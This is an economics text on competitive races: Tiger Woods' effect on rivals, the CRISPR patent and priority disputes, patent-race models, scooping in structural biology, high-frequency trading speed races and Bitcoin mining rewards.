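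Woods did not enter every tournament, so the economist Jennifer Brown could compare his rivals' scores with and without him. In *Quitters Never Win*, Brown (2011) found that golfers took about 0.2 more strokes in the first round when Woods played, and about 0.8 more over the whole tournament. The effect was larger for the highest-ranked players, roughly the top 20, who had the best chance of beating him. She estimated that they took 0.6 more strokes in the first round and 1.4 more over the tournament. She also estimated that this earned Woods about $6 million in extra prize money, according to Scientific American's *Tiger Woods Made Other Golfers Worse*.

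Simply comparing scores with and without Woods would exaggerate his effect on other players. Babington and colleagues, using tournaments from 1999 to 2006, found that top-ranked players averaged about 8 strokes under par without Woods and about 2 under par with him. Much of that difference probably comes from Woods choosing tournaments on harder courses. To correct for this, the studies compare each golfer with himself on the same course in different years, and adjust for weather, purse size and the strength of the rest of the field.

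Brown's explanation is that players put in less effort when they were less likely to win. They could instead have been intimidated, or have taken more risks to catch up. According to Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons* (2009), which covers an earlier version of her paper, she found no sign of riskier play and no significant sign of intimidation, and the effect disappeared when Woods was in a slump.

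A study of playing partners also counts against intimidation. The tour assigns golfers to small groups partly at random. *Peer Effects in the Workplace* (Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo, 2007) found that a partner's ability made no detectable difference to a player's score, and Babington and colleagues report that this was true even when the partner was Woods. The result is compatible with Brown's explanation, because Woods lowers a rival's chance of first prize whether or not they play in the same group.

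### The dispute over Brown's result

The more serious challenge is statistical. In a 2014 comment on Brown's paper, Connolly and Rendleman argued that her result weakened when they added tournaments she had left out, and again when they calculated the margin of error differently. The second change matters because golfers in the same tournament share the same weather, greens and hole positions. If a course plays unusually hard one week, 150 high scores may all reflect that one cause rather than 150 separate cases of discouragement. Brown had written that her findings held up under another way of calculating the margin of error.

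Babington and colleagues repeated the analysis with their own data. They estimated that Woods's presence added 1.1 strokes to top-ranked players' scores over a whole tournament, close to Brown's 1.4. After they allowed for shared conditions, however, the plausible range ran from about one stroke better to three strokes worse. The estimated first-round effect was 0.7 strokes, with a range that only just included zero. They lacked Brown's data on television audiences, which may account for part of the difference.

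They then looked for the same pattern around other dominant athletes. Relative to her closest rival, Annika Sörenstam won more often than Woods did, yet her presence had no reliable effect on the scores of other top women golfers. They also found no reliable effect on the best skiers when Hermann Maier or Lindsey Vonn raced. In the men's downhill, the lowest-ranked skiers were about 8 percentage points more likely to finish when Maier took part, although they may have learned from watching his practice runs.

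The estimates for Woods still suggest that his closest competitors lose about a stroke, but the data are too noisy to distinguish that loss from zero or from one twice as large. The results therefore do not rule out an effect from a dominant rival. They do make it hard to treat discouragement as a general rule, and the opposite effect remains possible among weaker athletes.

Theory also suggests that discouragement may be weak in golf. In one model that Babington and colleagues describe, a stronger rival always reduces effort when there are only two contestants, but in a larger field he has to be much stronger to do so. Another model, by Stefan Szymanski and Tommaso Valletti, shows the effect of a second prize. Amateurs racing the sprinter Usain Bolt for a single prize have no reason to run hard, but they will race one another for a second-place prize. Woods could take only one of the 65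 or more prizes, so everyone else still had something to play for.

These studies all use scores only from golfers who entered, so a player who skipped a tournament because Woods was in it does not appear in the comparison. In the all-pay example earlier, the weaker side stayed out a third of the time.

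## CRISPR gene editing: patents and credit for being first

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time. A rival who makes the same invention a month later gets no patent, whereas a golf tournament pays dozens of finishers. Scientists also compete for credit, most of which is supposed to go to whoever publishes first. The researchers who raced to develop CRISPR gene editing were competing for both patents and credit, and patent offices, courts and prize committees have disagreed about who won.

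CRISPR is a system that bacteria use against viruses. It includes Cas9, a protein that cuts DNA. A short strand of RNA, a molecule similar to DNA, guides Cas9 to its target, so researchers can choose where it cuts by changing the RNA. This lets them disable or rewrite a particular gene.

### The race and its claimants

In June 2012 Jennifer Doudna of the University of California, Berkeley, Emmanuelle Charpentier, then at Umeå University in Sweden, and their colleagues published an experiment showing that Cas9 and a single engineered guide could cut chosen DNA in a test tube. Virginijus Šikšnys in Vilnius had independently found that Cas9 could be aimed at chosen DNA, but a journal rejected his paper that spring and it was not published until September.

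The next step was to make the method work in eukaryotic cells, the cells with a nucleus that make up plants, animals and people. Feng Zhang's group at the Broad Institute, a research centre linked to Harvard and MIT, and George Church's group at Harvard both reported doing this in January 2013. Groups led by Doudna and the Korean scientist Jin-Soo Kim published similar results within weeks.

The patent applications came in a slightly different order. Doudna and Charpentier's side filed first, in May 2012. ToolGen, a Korean company that Kim founded, followed in October, and the chemicals company Sigma-Aldrich and the Broad Institute both filed in December. Broad paid for a faster examination and received its first US patent in April 2014, while the May 2012 application was still pending.

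### Who was first under American law

American patents now go to the first inventor to file, but these applications came in under an older law that favoured the first to invent. Mondaq's *PTAB Reaffirms Broad’s Priority In CRISPR-Cas9 Interference* explains that the winner under the older law is normally the first party to "reduce the invention to practice", or make it work. A slower party can still win if it had the complete idea earlier, known as conception, and then worked diligently until it succeeded. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal within the patent office, decides such cases in a proceeding called an interference.

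The board has heard two interferences between Broad and a group made up of the University of California, the University of Vienna and Charpentier. It ended the first in 2017 without deciding which side was first, because it considered their claims to be separate inventions. The second concerns the use of a single guide in eukaryotic cells. According to Sheppard Mullin's *PTAB Overly Relied On Statements Of Doubt In Determining Conception* (2026), the board found that Broad had made the method work in October 2012. It gave the California group a date of January 2013, because the group's earlier applications did not describe the invention fully enough. It ruled for Broad in 2022.

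The Californian side argued that it had conceived the invention first. The board had rejected this partly because the Californian scientists had written messages doubting whether their experiments had worked. On 12 May 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, overturned that part of the decision. According to White & Case's *Federal Circuit Clarifies Standard for Patent Conception in Ongoing CRISPR Dispute*, the court held that inventors can conceive an invention without knowing that it will work. It said the board should have asked whether the doubts led the scientists to change their idea, and whether an ordinary specialist could have carried it out by routine methods. The court agreed with the board about the earlier applications.

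The board reconsidered and ruled for Broad again on 26 March 2026. It found that moving CRISPR into eukaryotic cells was neither routine nor predictable, and that the Californian side's evidence showed only research in progress. That side appealed in May 2026, so the case remains open. Morrison Foerster's *Federal Circuit Vacates and Remands in Long-Pending Dispute over CRISPR IP* (2025) calls this one of several ongoing disputes over the technology. The patent office has also opened interferences involving ToolGen and Sigma-Aldrich.

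The parties' own accounts need some care. Editas Medicine (2026), which holds the exclusive licence to use Broad's disputed patents in medicines, describes the March ruling as the board's third decision that Broad was first. If that count includes the 2017 ruling, it is too high, because the board did not decide then who was first. The University of California's statement on the 2025 ruling credits Doudna and Charpentier with inventing CRISPR-Cas9 gene editing. Sterne Kessler, the university's law firm, reprints the statement in *Federal appeals court sends CRISPR-Cas9 patent case back to patent office* (2025).

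### Other rankings of the same race

The European Patent Office gives a patent to the first applicant, so laboratory notebooks showing earlier work don't help someone who files late. Broad lost its first European patent because the European application left out one of the applicants on its original American filing. Broad therefore could not rely on the December 2012 date, and the key papers were already public by the later date that applied instead. The office revoked the patent in 2018, and Broad lost its appeal in 2020.

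The Californian side received broad European patents and for some years was ahead in Europe while behind in the United States. Then an appeal board at the European Patent Office gave a preliminary opinion that the Californian side's first filing left out a detail needed to make the method work. In 2024 the Californian side asked the office to revoke two of its own main patents, apparently to avoid a damaging final ruling.

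| Authority | Basis for ranking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kavli Prize, 2018 | Development of CRISPR-Cas9 as a tool | Charpentier, Doudna and Šikšnys |
| Nobel Prize in Chemistry, 2020 | Development of the method | Charpentier and Doudna |
| American patent board, 2022 and 2026 | First to invent the use in eukaryotic cells | Broad |
| European Patent Office | First valid filing | Broad's first patent revoked in 2018; the Californian side gave up two in 2024 |

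The judges disagreed partly because they were assessing different achievements. The Nobel committee rewarded the method itself, and the American patent board judged a later step. But even where the achievement was the same, the ranking depended on rules that the scientists had little reason to think about in 2012, such as whose name had to appear on which form.

Money from Casgevy, the first approved CRISPR therapy, reaches both sides of the patent dispute. British regulators approved the drug in November 2023 for sickle cell disease and another inherited blood disorder. Vertex Pharmaceuticals developed it with CRISPR Therapeutics, which Charpentier co-founded and which has a licence to her patent rights. CRISPR Therapeutics receives 40% of the profits. In December 2023 Vertex also bought a licence from Editas for $50 million, with a possible further $50 million and annual fees of $10 million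 to $40 million until 2034. Editas passes part of this on to Broad and Harvard. A final ruling for either side would not undo a decade of investment in the other's companies. ToolGen and Šikšnys have earned far less from the technology.

### Races without memory

Economists were modeling patent races long before CRISPR. Early papers include Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) and two 1980 articles, one by Tom Lee and Louis Wilde and the other by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz. All three model memoryless races, in which the chance of finishing in the next moment depends on present effort and not on past progress. A laboratory that has searched for ten years is therefore no closer to success than one that started today and is making the same effort. Doraszelski (2003) traces this property to the assumption that discovery times follow an exponential distribution, which also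 describes radioactive decay.

A firm's hazard rate, h, measures how likely it is to succeed at any given time. A rate of 0.1 a year means that in any single day the firm has about one chance in 3,650. In a short moment, the chance that firm i succeeds is proportional to h_i, and the chance that anyone succeeds is proportional to the sum of all the rates. So if someone succeeds at that moment, the chance that it is firm i is

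h_i / (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n)

This fraction is the same at every moment, so it is also the firm's chance of winning the race. The online notes *Loury (1979)* (2010) compare it to a contest success function. If the hazard rate is proportional to spending, the fraction takes the ratio form with r = 1, so a firm with 10% of the research spending has a 10% chance of being first.

Suppose a small firm succeeds at a rate of 0.1 a year and its rivals at a combined rate of 0.9. Alone, the firm would need ten years on average. With the rivals, the race lasts one year on average, even when the small firm wins. A small firm that wins has been lucky early, because the race seldom lasts long enough for it to win any other way.

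The result depends on constant returns, where doubling a firm's spending doubles its hazard rate. If the rate rises only with the square root of spending, perhaps because a large laboratory repeats its own failures, a firm with 10% of the spending against a single rival with 90% wins 25% of the time. If the rate rises with the square of spending, because large teams can afford equipment and specialists that small ones lack, the same firm wins only about 1% of the time, even though the race is still memoryless.

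Whether a small firm should enter depends on when it pays for research. In Lee and Wilde's version, a firm pays only while the race continues. With a prize of 100 and costs of 5 a year, a firm with a success rate of 0.1 a year gains 10 a year on average from its chance of winning, so research is worthwhile however many rivals it has. Rivals can lower its expected profit from 50 to 5, because the race usually ends before it succeeds, but they cannot make the profit negative. In Loury's version, firms pay at the start. If the same firm had to pay 20 in advance, it would expect to gain 80 alone but lose 10 against the same rivals, so it would not enter against them.

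### Ten races instead of one

A 10% chance of one patent is a poor basis for a company, but a firm can enter many races. If it does 10% of the research in each of ten independent races, and so has a 10% chance of winning each, it wins one on average. Its chance of winning none is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. It wins exactly one 39% of the time and two or more 26% of the time. With fifty races, it almost always wins at least one.

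Spreading the budget across races works better here than putting it all into one, because each extra unit of research spent on the same race adds less to the chance of winning than the last. If the rivals do not react, putting everything into one race sets ten units of research against their nine and wins about 53% of the time. That gives an expected 0.53 patents instead of one, and a lower chance of winning anything at all.

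The strategy-stealing assumption is a good approximation when there are many independent, memoryless races with constant returns. A firm with a tenth of the research can copy how everyone else divides their money and get about a tenth of the patents. The approximation fails if the races are linked. If the winner of one of ten races gets a tool that helps it win the other nine, the small firm is effectively in a single race, with a 10% chance of a large prize and a 90% chance of little or nothing.

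### When a small lead ends the race

Past work often improves a laboratory's chances. One that has spent a year learning to grow a difficult cell line is more likely to succeed next month than one just starting. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, shows how this can change the outcome of a race. In the basic model, two firms have the same costs, and each firm's hazard rate rises with its experience. The prize is large enough for one firm to profit if it works alone, but too small for two firms that both stay until the end. One firm starts slightly earlier, and both can see this.

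For example, suppose the prize is 100, research costs 50 a year, and a firm's hazard rate is half its years of experience. On average, a single firm would take about 1.8 years and make a profit of about 11. If two firms started together and neither gave up, the race would last about 1.25 years on average, and each would spend about 63 for an even chance of winning 100.

If one firm had a one-month lead and both stayed in the race, the follower would still win about 47% of the time. In the model, though, the follower gives up at once.

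The follower never starts, because it can see in advance that it would lose money. A firm cannot recover what it has already spent, so it decides whether to continue based only on its future prospects, which improve with experience. After about 3.4 months of work, the leader can expect to break even from then on, even against a rival that never quits. The follower has by then worked for 2.4 months and needs about 3.8 to reach the same position, so it cannot hope to make the leader quit, and it loses money if the leader stays.

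The follower would stay in if the prize were larger. With a prize of 150, it would win 47% of the time and could expect a profit of about 11. In this model, a small lead is decisive only when the prize is too small for both firms to compete profitably.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reached a similar conclusion about a race for a single prize with a fixed finishing line. They found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition affects at most the first stage. Which player wins depends on how much each values the prize, how patient and efficient each is, and how far each has to go. In a patent race, this means an established monopolist may have little to fear from a challenger.

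Unlike the memoryless race, these models assume that past research raises the present chance of success. Without that assumption nobody can be ahead, so no rival gives up because it is behind. When past research does count, the result also depends on whether the follower can take the lead, which Fudenberg and colleagues call leapfrogging. In their basic model, the follower can win by luck but can never become the more likely winner.

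### How a follower can stay in

Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways a firm can leapfrog its rival. One can occur in a race with two stages, such as a basic discovery and then a usable product. A firm with less experience may still make the basic discovery first, and its rival may then have to quit. That possibility is enough to keep the follower in the race, at least for a while.

The other is secrecy. In a further model, the firms move towards the finish in steps. In each period a firm can stand still, take one step cheaply or take two steps at more than twice the cost, without seeing its rival's move in that period. Firms that are level take two steps at a time, at least near the end. A firm two or more steps behind gives up. A firm one step behind sometimes tries to catch up, and the leader sometimes pays for two steps to stop it.

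Suppose that the patent is worth 100, one step costs 8 and two steps cost 20. The leader has one step left and the follower has two. In equilibrium, the leader takes a single step 40% of the time, and the follower takes both steps at once 24% of the time. The follower catches up only when both happen, and then each firm has an even chance of the patent. The follower therefore has about a 5% chance of winning and breaks even on average. If the whole race is four steps long, the follower has made 40% of the two firms' combined progress so far. The sooner firms can see each other's progress, the smaller the lead that makes a follower quit.

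This effect is weaker when research depends partly on luck. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that effort rises as the gap narrows. The follower keeps going, but its lower effort worsens its position. In the tournament model, effort also falls when one player is far ahead, but both players reduce their effort equally. Several models of AI laboratories use these ideas about leads and catching up.

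CRISPR does not fit the simplest of these models. The June 2012 paper showed that Doudna and Charpentier's team had completed the first stage, but several groups continued to the second, and the American board has so far decided that one of them won it. The prize was probably large enough to support more than one competitor. Readers also learned from the paper how the single guide worked, whereas in the two-stage model a firm learns only that its rival has succeeded. The groups could not see each other's unpublished work on eukaryotic cells, so none could be sure it was behind.

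### What a beaten scientist loses

One might expect credit for a discovery to go entirely to the first team, as a patent does. Partha Dasgupta and Paul David suggested in 1994 that this could happen because a team that publishes second cannot prove it would have succeeded without reading the first team's paper. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found a field where the second team can provide that proof.

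Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, must upload each new structure to the Protein Data Bank before a journal publishes it. The bank keeps the data secret until around the date of publication, usually for two to six months. If two teams uploaded the same or a very similar protein before either structure became public, both must have finished independently. The team whose structure became public first won, and the other was "scooped". Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races that took place between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

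One race was over the structure of two proteins that work together to break down toxins. A team in Leiden collected its data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team uploaded its structure one week earlier, and the structure became public two months earlier. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while the Leiden paper appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

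Comparing winners and losers is fair only if the winners would not have done better anyway. Winning teams were somewhat more likely to come from one of the world's top 50 universities (28%, against 22% of losing teams), but the two groups' structures were almost equal in quality. Adjusting for the teams' characteristics reduced the estimated loss of citations only from about a quarter to about a fifth.

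Hill and Stein found that 88% of winning projects reached publication, and losing projects were 2.6 percentage points less likely to be published. Losers were also about 6 points less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals, from a base of 32%. They received 21% fewer citations over five years, so the loser got about 44% of the two papers' combined citations and the winner got 56%. Most of this gap came from the journals in which the papers appeared, since losers received only about 4% fewer citations than winners in the same journal.

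Weak competitors do fairly well under this prize schedule. A laboratory that finished first only one time in ten against the same rival would still collect about 45% of the citations on average. The figure applies only to teams that finish, so it leaves out any group that could not afford the equipment or gave up early.

Reputation matters more than the order of finishing. Hill and Stein classified laboratories as having high or low reputations, based on the number of citations predicted from their past record.

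| Laboratory | Share of citations if it wins | Share if it loses |
|---|---|---|
| High reputation, against low | 65% | 54% |
| Low reputation, against high | 46% | 35% |

Winning adds 11 points for either laboratory and having the better reputation adds 19, so a well-known laboratory that loses gets more of the credit than the unknown one that beat it. Hill and Stein found very little difference in the measured quality of the structures, so readers and editors seem to rely on names. An unknown group that did the same work as a famous one would still get less credit, much like Adler's equally talented singer who lacks the star's popularity.

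Losing also harms scientists' careers beyond the paper itself. Over the next five years, scientists on losing teams received 20% fewer citations to their other work. The figure was 34% for early-career scientists and 16% for the rest. Early-career scientists were also about 12% less likely to publish anything else in the life sciences during that time.

Teams that lost before uploading their structure had more opportunity to respond. They took 1.4 years longer to go from experiment to upload than teams that lost after uploading. They also tended to include more structures, write more about what the protein does, and use the winner's published structure to help solve their own. Even so, their citation gap was larger, at 28%. This comparison is less reliable, because teams that continue after a rival has published are probably unusually determined.

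### What scientists expect to lose

Hill and Stein also asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project. The 822 who replied were much more pessimistic than the data justify. The imaginary project was good enough for *Science*, so the last column of the table covers only races where one team published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* and the loser learned early that it had lost.

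| | Scientists' average guess | All races | Most comparable races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first after they submit | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance that the beaten paper still gets published | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Multiplying the first and last rows gives a rough expected loss of citations on a finished project. It is about 16% using the respondents' guesses but only about 1% using the comparable races. The respondents were closer on journal impact. They expected the beaten paper to fall by 2.9 standard deviations, and in the comparable races it fell by 1.2, which is still a large drop.

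Only 9% of the scientists contacted answered the survey, and those who worry about rivals may have been more willing to reply. Respondents may also have been thinking of other ways to lose a race, such as a rival publishing a paper on the same protein that overlaps with theirs in ideas but not in the structure. The measured penalty may not apply to other fields either. A protein has one correct structure, so a second paper adds less than it might in economics. But the second paper confirms an experimental result, which has some value that a second proof of the same theorem may lack.

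The scientists' guesses matter even if they are wrong, because people decide how fast to work based on what they think they will lose. In a companion study, Hill and Stein found that competition to publish first leads structural biologists to rush and produce lower-quality work. Some journals now offer a grace period in which they will still consider a paper after a rival publishes the same result.

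## Stock-exchange speed races and Bitcoin mining

Trading firms on stock exchanges race to act on the same news, and Bitcoin miners race to add the next entry to a shared record of payments. In both contests, one participant takes each prize and the rest get nothing. Both repeat many times a day, which should even out a small participant's luck, as it did for the firm that entered fifty patent races. Small miners do win about as often as their share of the computing power predicts, but the slower trading firms win very few races.

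### How a speed race starts

High-frequency trading firms use computers to buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. Many are market makers, which offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. They earn the gap between the two prices, called the spread. An offer stays open until someone accepts it or the firm cancels it.

Suppose a firm offers to sell a share at £10.00, and news arrives that makes it worth £10.05. The firm rushes to cancel its offer while its rivals rush to accept it, and whoever is first gains 5p a share. Traders call accepting an out-of-date offer sniping. The news is often a price change somewhere else. When S&P 500 futures jump in Chicago, for example, the price of every fund that tracks the index should jump too.

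In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blamed exchange rules for these races. Exchanges handle messages continuously and one at a time. If ten firms see the news at once and react with identical equipment, the exchange still handles one message first, and its sender takes the whole profit. A lead of a millionth of a second is therefore worth as much as a longer one. Firms pay for microwave links, specialised chips and space beside the exchange's computers whether they win or not, as in the all-pay contest.

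Suppose five equally fast firms compete and each race is worth £100. One firm makes the market and the other four try to snipe its offers. Each firm wins a fifth of the races, so a sniper gains £20 per race on average. The market maker loses £100 whenever a sniper wins, which is four times out of five, so it loses £80 per race on average. It will make the market only if it earns as much as a sniper, so it must collect £100 per race from the spread. Ordinary investors therefore pay the whole £100, and each fast firm keeps £20 before paying for its equipment.

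If the equipment costs less than £20, other firms will buy it too, until little profit is left. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm must invest in speed to protect itself, although the firms' spending cancels out.

A slow firm cannot snipe. It can still make a market, but snipers will trade against its outdated quotes in every race. It loses £100 per race and earns £100 from the spread, so its average gain is zero, like that of the weaker contestant in the all-pay contest. A firm with 1% of the fast firms' budget could copy their software, but it could not buy 1% of a microwave link.

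### Races on the London Stock Exchange

For years nobody could measure these races directly, because the data that exchanges publish leave out failed orders, and so the losers. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses records that include them. Britain's financial regulator, which employed Aquilina and O'Neill, requested every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange concerning shares in 350 large companies. The records cover 43 trading days in 2015 and contain 2.2 billion messages, including orders that arrived after the shares had gone and cancellations that came too late.

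The researchers counted a race whenever at least two participants went after the same offers within a very short window, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The window was at most half a millisecond, and often shorter.

Among the 100 largest companies, the average share had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If the messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have come as close together as those in a race. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. These margins are so small that in about 4% of races the exchange's equipment put the later message first. For the average share, a day's races lasted 0.043 seconds in total but accounted for about a fifth of the trading.

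A few firms won most of the races. The table gives rounded figures.

| Firms, ranked by races won | Share of races won | Share of races where the firm was the first loser |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 21% | 18% |
| 2nd | 18% | 27% |
| 3rd | 15% | 19% |
| 4th to 6th combined | 28% | 22% |
| All others | 18% | 15% |

Among the leading firms, winning a race looks largely like luck. The second-ranked firm lost more often than it won, and no firm came close to winning every time. Outside this group, four firms won only 2% to 4% of races each, and all the rest combined won at most a tenth. The study has no figures on what each firm spent, so it cannot show how much spending affects the outcome. But the pattern fits a contest where firms must first pay for top speed and luck then decides among those that have it.

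The average race was worth only about £2 to the winner. About a fifth of races showed a loss one second later, because the price had moved back. But together the races were worth an estimated £60 million a year in the United Kingdom and about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. The worldwide estimate is rough because it extrapolates from one exchange in one autumn. Aquilina and colleagues give a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

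Small participants can lose money in races they don't enter, when faster firms accept their out-of-date offers. Firms outside the top six made 58% of the offers accepted during races but accepted only about 20% of them. The races cost any one investor little, about 0.005% of the amount traded, or 50p on a £10,000 purchase. Ending them would cut the cost of trading by an estimated 17%.

It is harder to say how common races are today. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of the CME futures exchange in Chicago, treats races as the leading explanation for orders that arrive millionths of a second apart. But it uses a public data feed that leaves out failed attempts.

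### Auctions in place of races

Budish and colleagues proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short fixed period, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price.

This makes a small lead almost worthless. A firm that is 10 millionths of a second ahead benefits only if the news breaks in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction, which happens about one time in 10,000. Otherwise its order and its rivals' orders go into the same auction, where arriving first does not help and the firms must compete on price. In the example, several firms want the shares on offer at £10.00, so they bid the price up to nearly £10.05. Most of the 5p then goes to the market maker, which leaves little profit for the firms that were racing.

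*Libra* (2019), a paper on the design of exchanges, gives a formula for the chance that the slower of two firms gets a trade:

chance = ½ × (L − d) / L

If auctions take place every L seconds and one firm is d seconds slower than its rival, both orders reach the same auction with probability (L − d)/L. The formula assumes that each firm is then equally likely to get the trade, so the slower firm wins with probability (L − d)/(2L). A firm that is 1 millisecond behind never wins under continuous trading. It wins 25% of the time with auctions every 2 milliseconds, 33% with auctions every 3 milliseconds, and 49.5% with auctions every 100 milliseconds.

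In this example, the slower firm keeps the same equipment and budget, and only the rules change. Frequent batch auctions do not give small firms a proportional share of the old profits, since most of those profits disappear. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) reports that no major exchange has adopted these auctions, although some have tried related ideas. Aquilina and colleagues note that the few firms that profit from the races have a strong reason to keep the present system.

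### Why a miner's odds equal its share

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. Thousands of computers keep copies of its payment record, and about every ten minutes a miner adds a block of new payments. To add a block, the miner must find a number that gives a sufficiently small result when put through a fixed formula with the block's contents. As far as anyone knows, the fastest method is to guess at random. The miner who succeeds receives 3.125 new bitcoins plus the fees attached to the payments.

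Every guess has the same tiny chance of being right, and a wrong guess gives no clue about the next one. Mining is therefore a memoryless race, as in the early models of patent races. It has constant returns because two machines make twice as many guesses as one. A miner with 1% of the world's mining power makes 1% of the guesses and finds 1% of the blocks on average, which is the ratio form with r = 1.

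The prize also stays the same however many machines join. After every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, the software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty to keep the average time per block near ten minutes. An extra machine therefore changes who gets the new bitcoins but has no lasting effect on how many are issued.

### A miner with 0.001% of the power

According to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026), miners were making about 1,039 quintillion guesses a second in late November 2026. A miner making 0.001% of those guesses, or about 10 quadrillion a second, had a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding each block. A block was worth about 3.14 bitcoins including fees, or $188,000 at $59,864 per bitcoin.

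The miner's expected income is about $271 a day, or $99,000 a year. But it finds a block only once every 100,000 blocks on average, and at ten minutes each that is 694 days, or 1.9 years. The wait is often much longer:

| Time spent mining alone | Chance of having found no block |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 59% |
| 2 years | 35% |
| 5 years | 7% |

These figures assume that the miner's share stays at 0.001%, so if the other miners add machines, it must add some too.

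Meanwhile the miner must pay for electricity. If its machines draw 180 kilowatts, a plausible figure for recent hardware, and power costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill is $216 a day. That leaves an average daily profit of $55 before the cost of the machines, but over the average wait the miner pays about $150,000 before it receives anything.

Almost all small miners avoid this problem by joining a mining pool, which combines its members' guesses and shares out the rewards. Members prove how much work they have done by sending in near misses. Many pools pay a fixed rate for this work, so this miner would receive its $271 every day, minus a fee. Foundry, which runs the largest pool but does no mining itself, provides its members with "a predictable cash flow", as Fortune put it in 2026.

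Pooling works better for miners than for the two weak comedians, because miners' guesses add up. Apart from the pool's fee, it leaves their average income unchanged. Few blocks now go to miners working alone. EconoTimes' *Independent Bitcoin Miners Find 41 Blocks So Far in 2026* (2026) counts 41 such blocks up to 28 November, when miners had found roughly 48,000 blocks in total that year.

### Why the rule has to be proportional

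Could Bitcoin use a rule that is kinder to small miners? Leshno and Strack (2020), in *Bitcoin: An Axiomatic Approach and an Impossibility Theorem*, asked which rules could work in a system that anyone can join without giving a name. They set three conditions:

- The rule treats miners anonymously, so a miner's reward does not depend on who the miner is.
- Miners gain nothing by merging.
- A miner gains nothing by pretending to be several miners.

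They proved that only a rule equivalent to Bitcoin's, where each miner's chance equals its share of the computing power, meets all three conditions.

Suppose there are 100 identical machines and one miner owns 30 of them. If every machine were registered under a separate name, the rule would have to give each a 1% chance, because the machines are identical, and the miner would win 30% of the time. If registering all 30 under one name gave the miner a better chance, miners would merge. If it gave a worse chance, they would split up. A rule that encourages neither must therefore give the miner exactly a 30% chance, and the same argument applies to every other miner.

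Setting r = 0.5 in the ratio form would help small miners, but large miners could get around it. A miner with 1% of the power would have a 9% chance against a single rival with 99%, but if the rival posed as ninety-nine miners with 1% each, that chance would fall back to 1%. Golf can use handicaps because the organisers know who is playing. With r = 2, small miners would be tempted to merge instead of large ones being tempted to split.

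*An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* also shows that only the proportional rule meets similar conditions. So in an open, anonymous contest, a small holder cannot get more than a proportional chance of winning, because large holders can pose as many small ones.

Leshno and Strack's impossibility theorem shows that no rule can meet all three conditions when miners dislike risk. Two such miners always gain by merging and sharing their rewards, because their income becomes steadier even if its average stays the same. This fits the popularity of pools, which let miners share the risk while each keeps its own machines.

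### How cheap electricity concentrates mining

The proportional rule rewards miners in proportion to their computing power, but it does not determine how much power each can afford. *Bitcoin: A Natural Oligopoly* (Arnosti and Weinberg, 2018) studies how much computing power miners would buy if some could get it more cheaply than others. Such differences are common because electricity prices vary widely from place to place.

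In one model of Bitcoin mining, miners split a fixed prize in proportion to their computing power. Part of what a new machine wins comes from its owner's other machines. That part is 20% for a miner with 20% of the power and almost nothing for a tiny miner. Large miners therefore have less reason to expand, and if all miners have the same costs, they end up the same size.

A miner with lower costs can afford to take more from itself, so it keeps expanding for longer. Each miner's share works out as

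share = 1 − c / c*

where c is the miner's cost per unit of power, and c* is the cost at which mining stops being worthwhile. A miner whose costs are 20% below c* ends up with 20% of all the power. Everyone still mining has costs below c*. So if one miner's costs are 20% lower than those of any other active miner, it must have at least 20% of the total.

The table applies the formula to 100 miners, some of whom have costs 20% lower than the rest.

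| Miners with 20% lower costs | Share of each low-cost miner | Share of each other miner |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1% |
| 1 | 20.6% | 0.80% |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.60% |
| 4 | 20.2% | 0.20% |
| 5 | 20% | 0 |

With five low-cost miners, the other ninety-five drop out. In general, a miner can decide whether to mine by calculating how many percent lower each lower-cost miner's costs are than its own, then adding up the percentages. If the total is 100 or more, it should not mine.

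Profits are even less equal than shares, because in this model a miner's profit, as a fraction of the prize, is the square of its share. A miner with 1% of the computing power wins 1% of the prize, spends 99% of its winnings on mining and keeps 0.01% of the prize. A miner with 20% spends 80% of its winnings and keeps 4% of the prize. It has 20 times the small miner's share and makes 400 times the profit. The small miner can copy the large one's methods but can't get the same contract for cheap hydroelectric power.

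Economies of scale concentrate mining further. Large miners may pay less per machine for power and cooling, which has the same effect as raising r above 1. Arnosti and Weinberg show that at most 11 miners can stay in business with r = 1.1, and at most 21 with r = 1.05, even if all face the same costs. Established miners can then keep out even a newcomer with slightly lower costs.

Bitcoin's rules also give large miners a small advantage. Sometimes two miners find a block at almost the same time, and only one of the blocks can count, usually the one that the next block is built on. A large miner is more likely to find that next block and build it on its own earlier one.

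### How concentrated mining is now

Most current figures give the shares of mining pools, which do not show who owns the machines. Arnosti and Weinberg cite a 2017 report estimating that eleven large organisations controlled more than half of the world's mining power. That estimate supports their argument better than pool figures do, but it is old.

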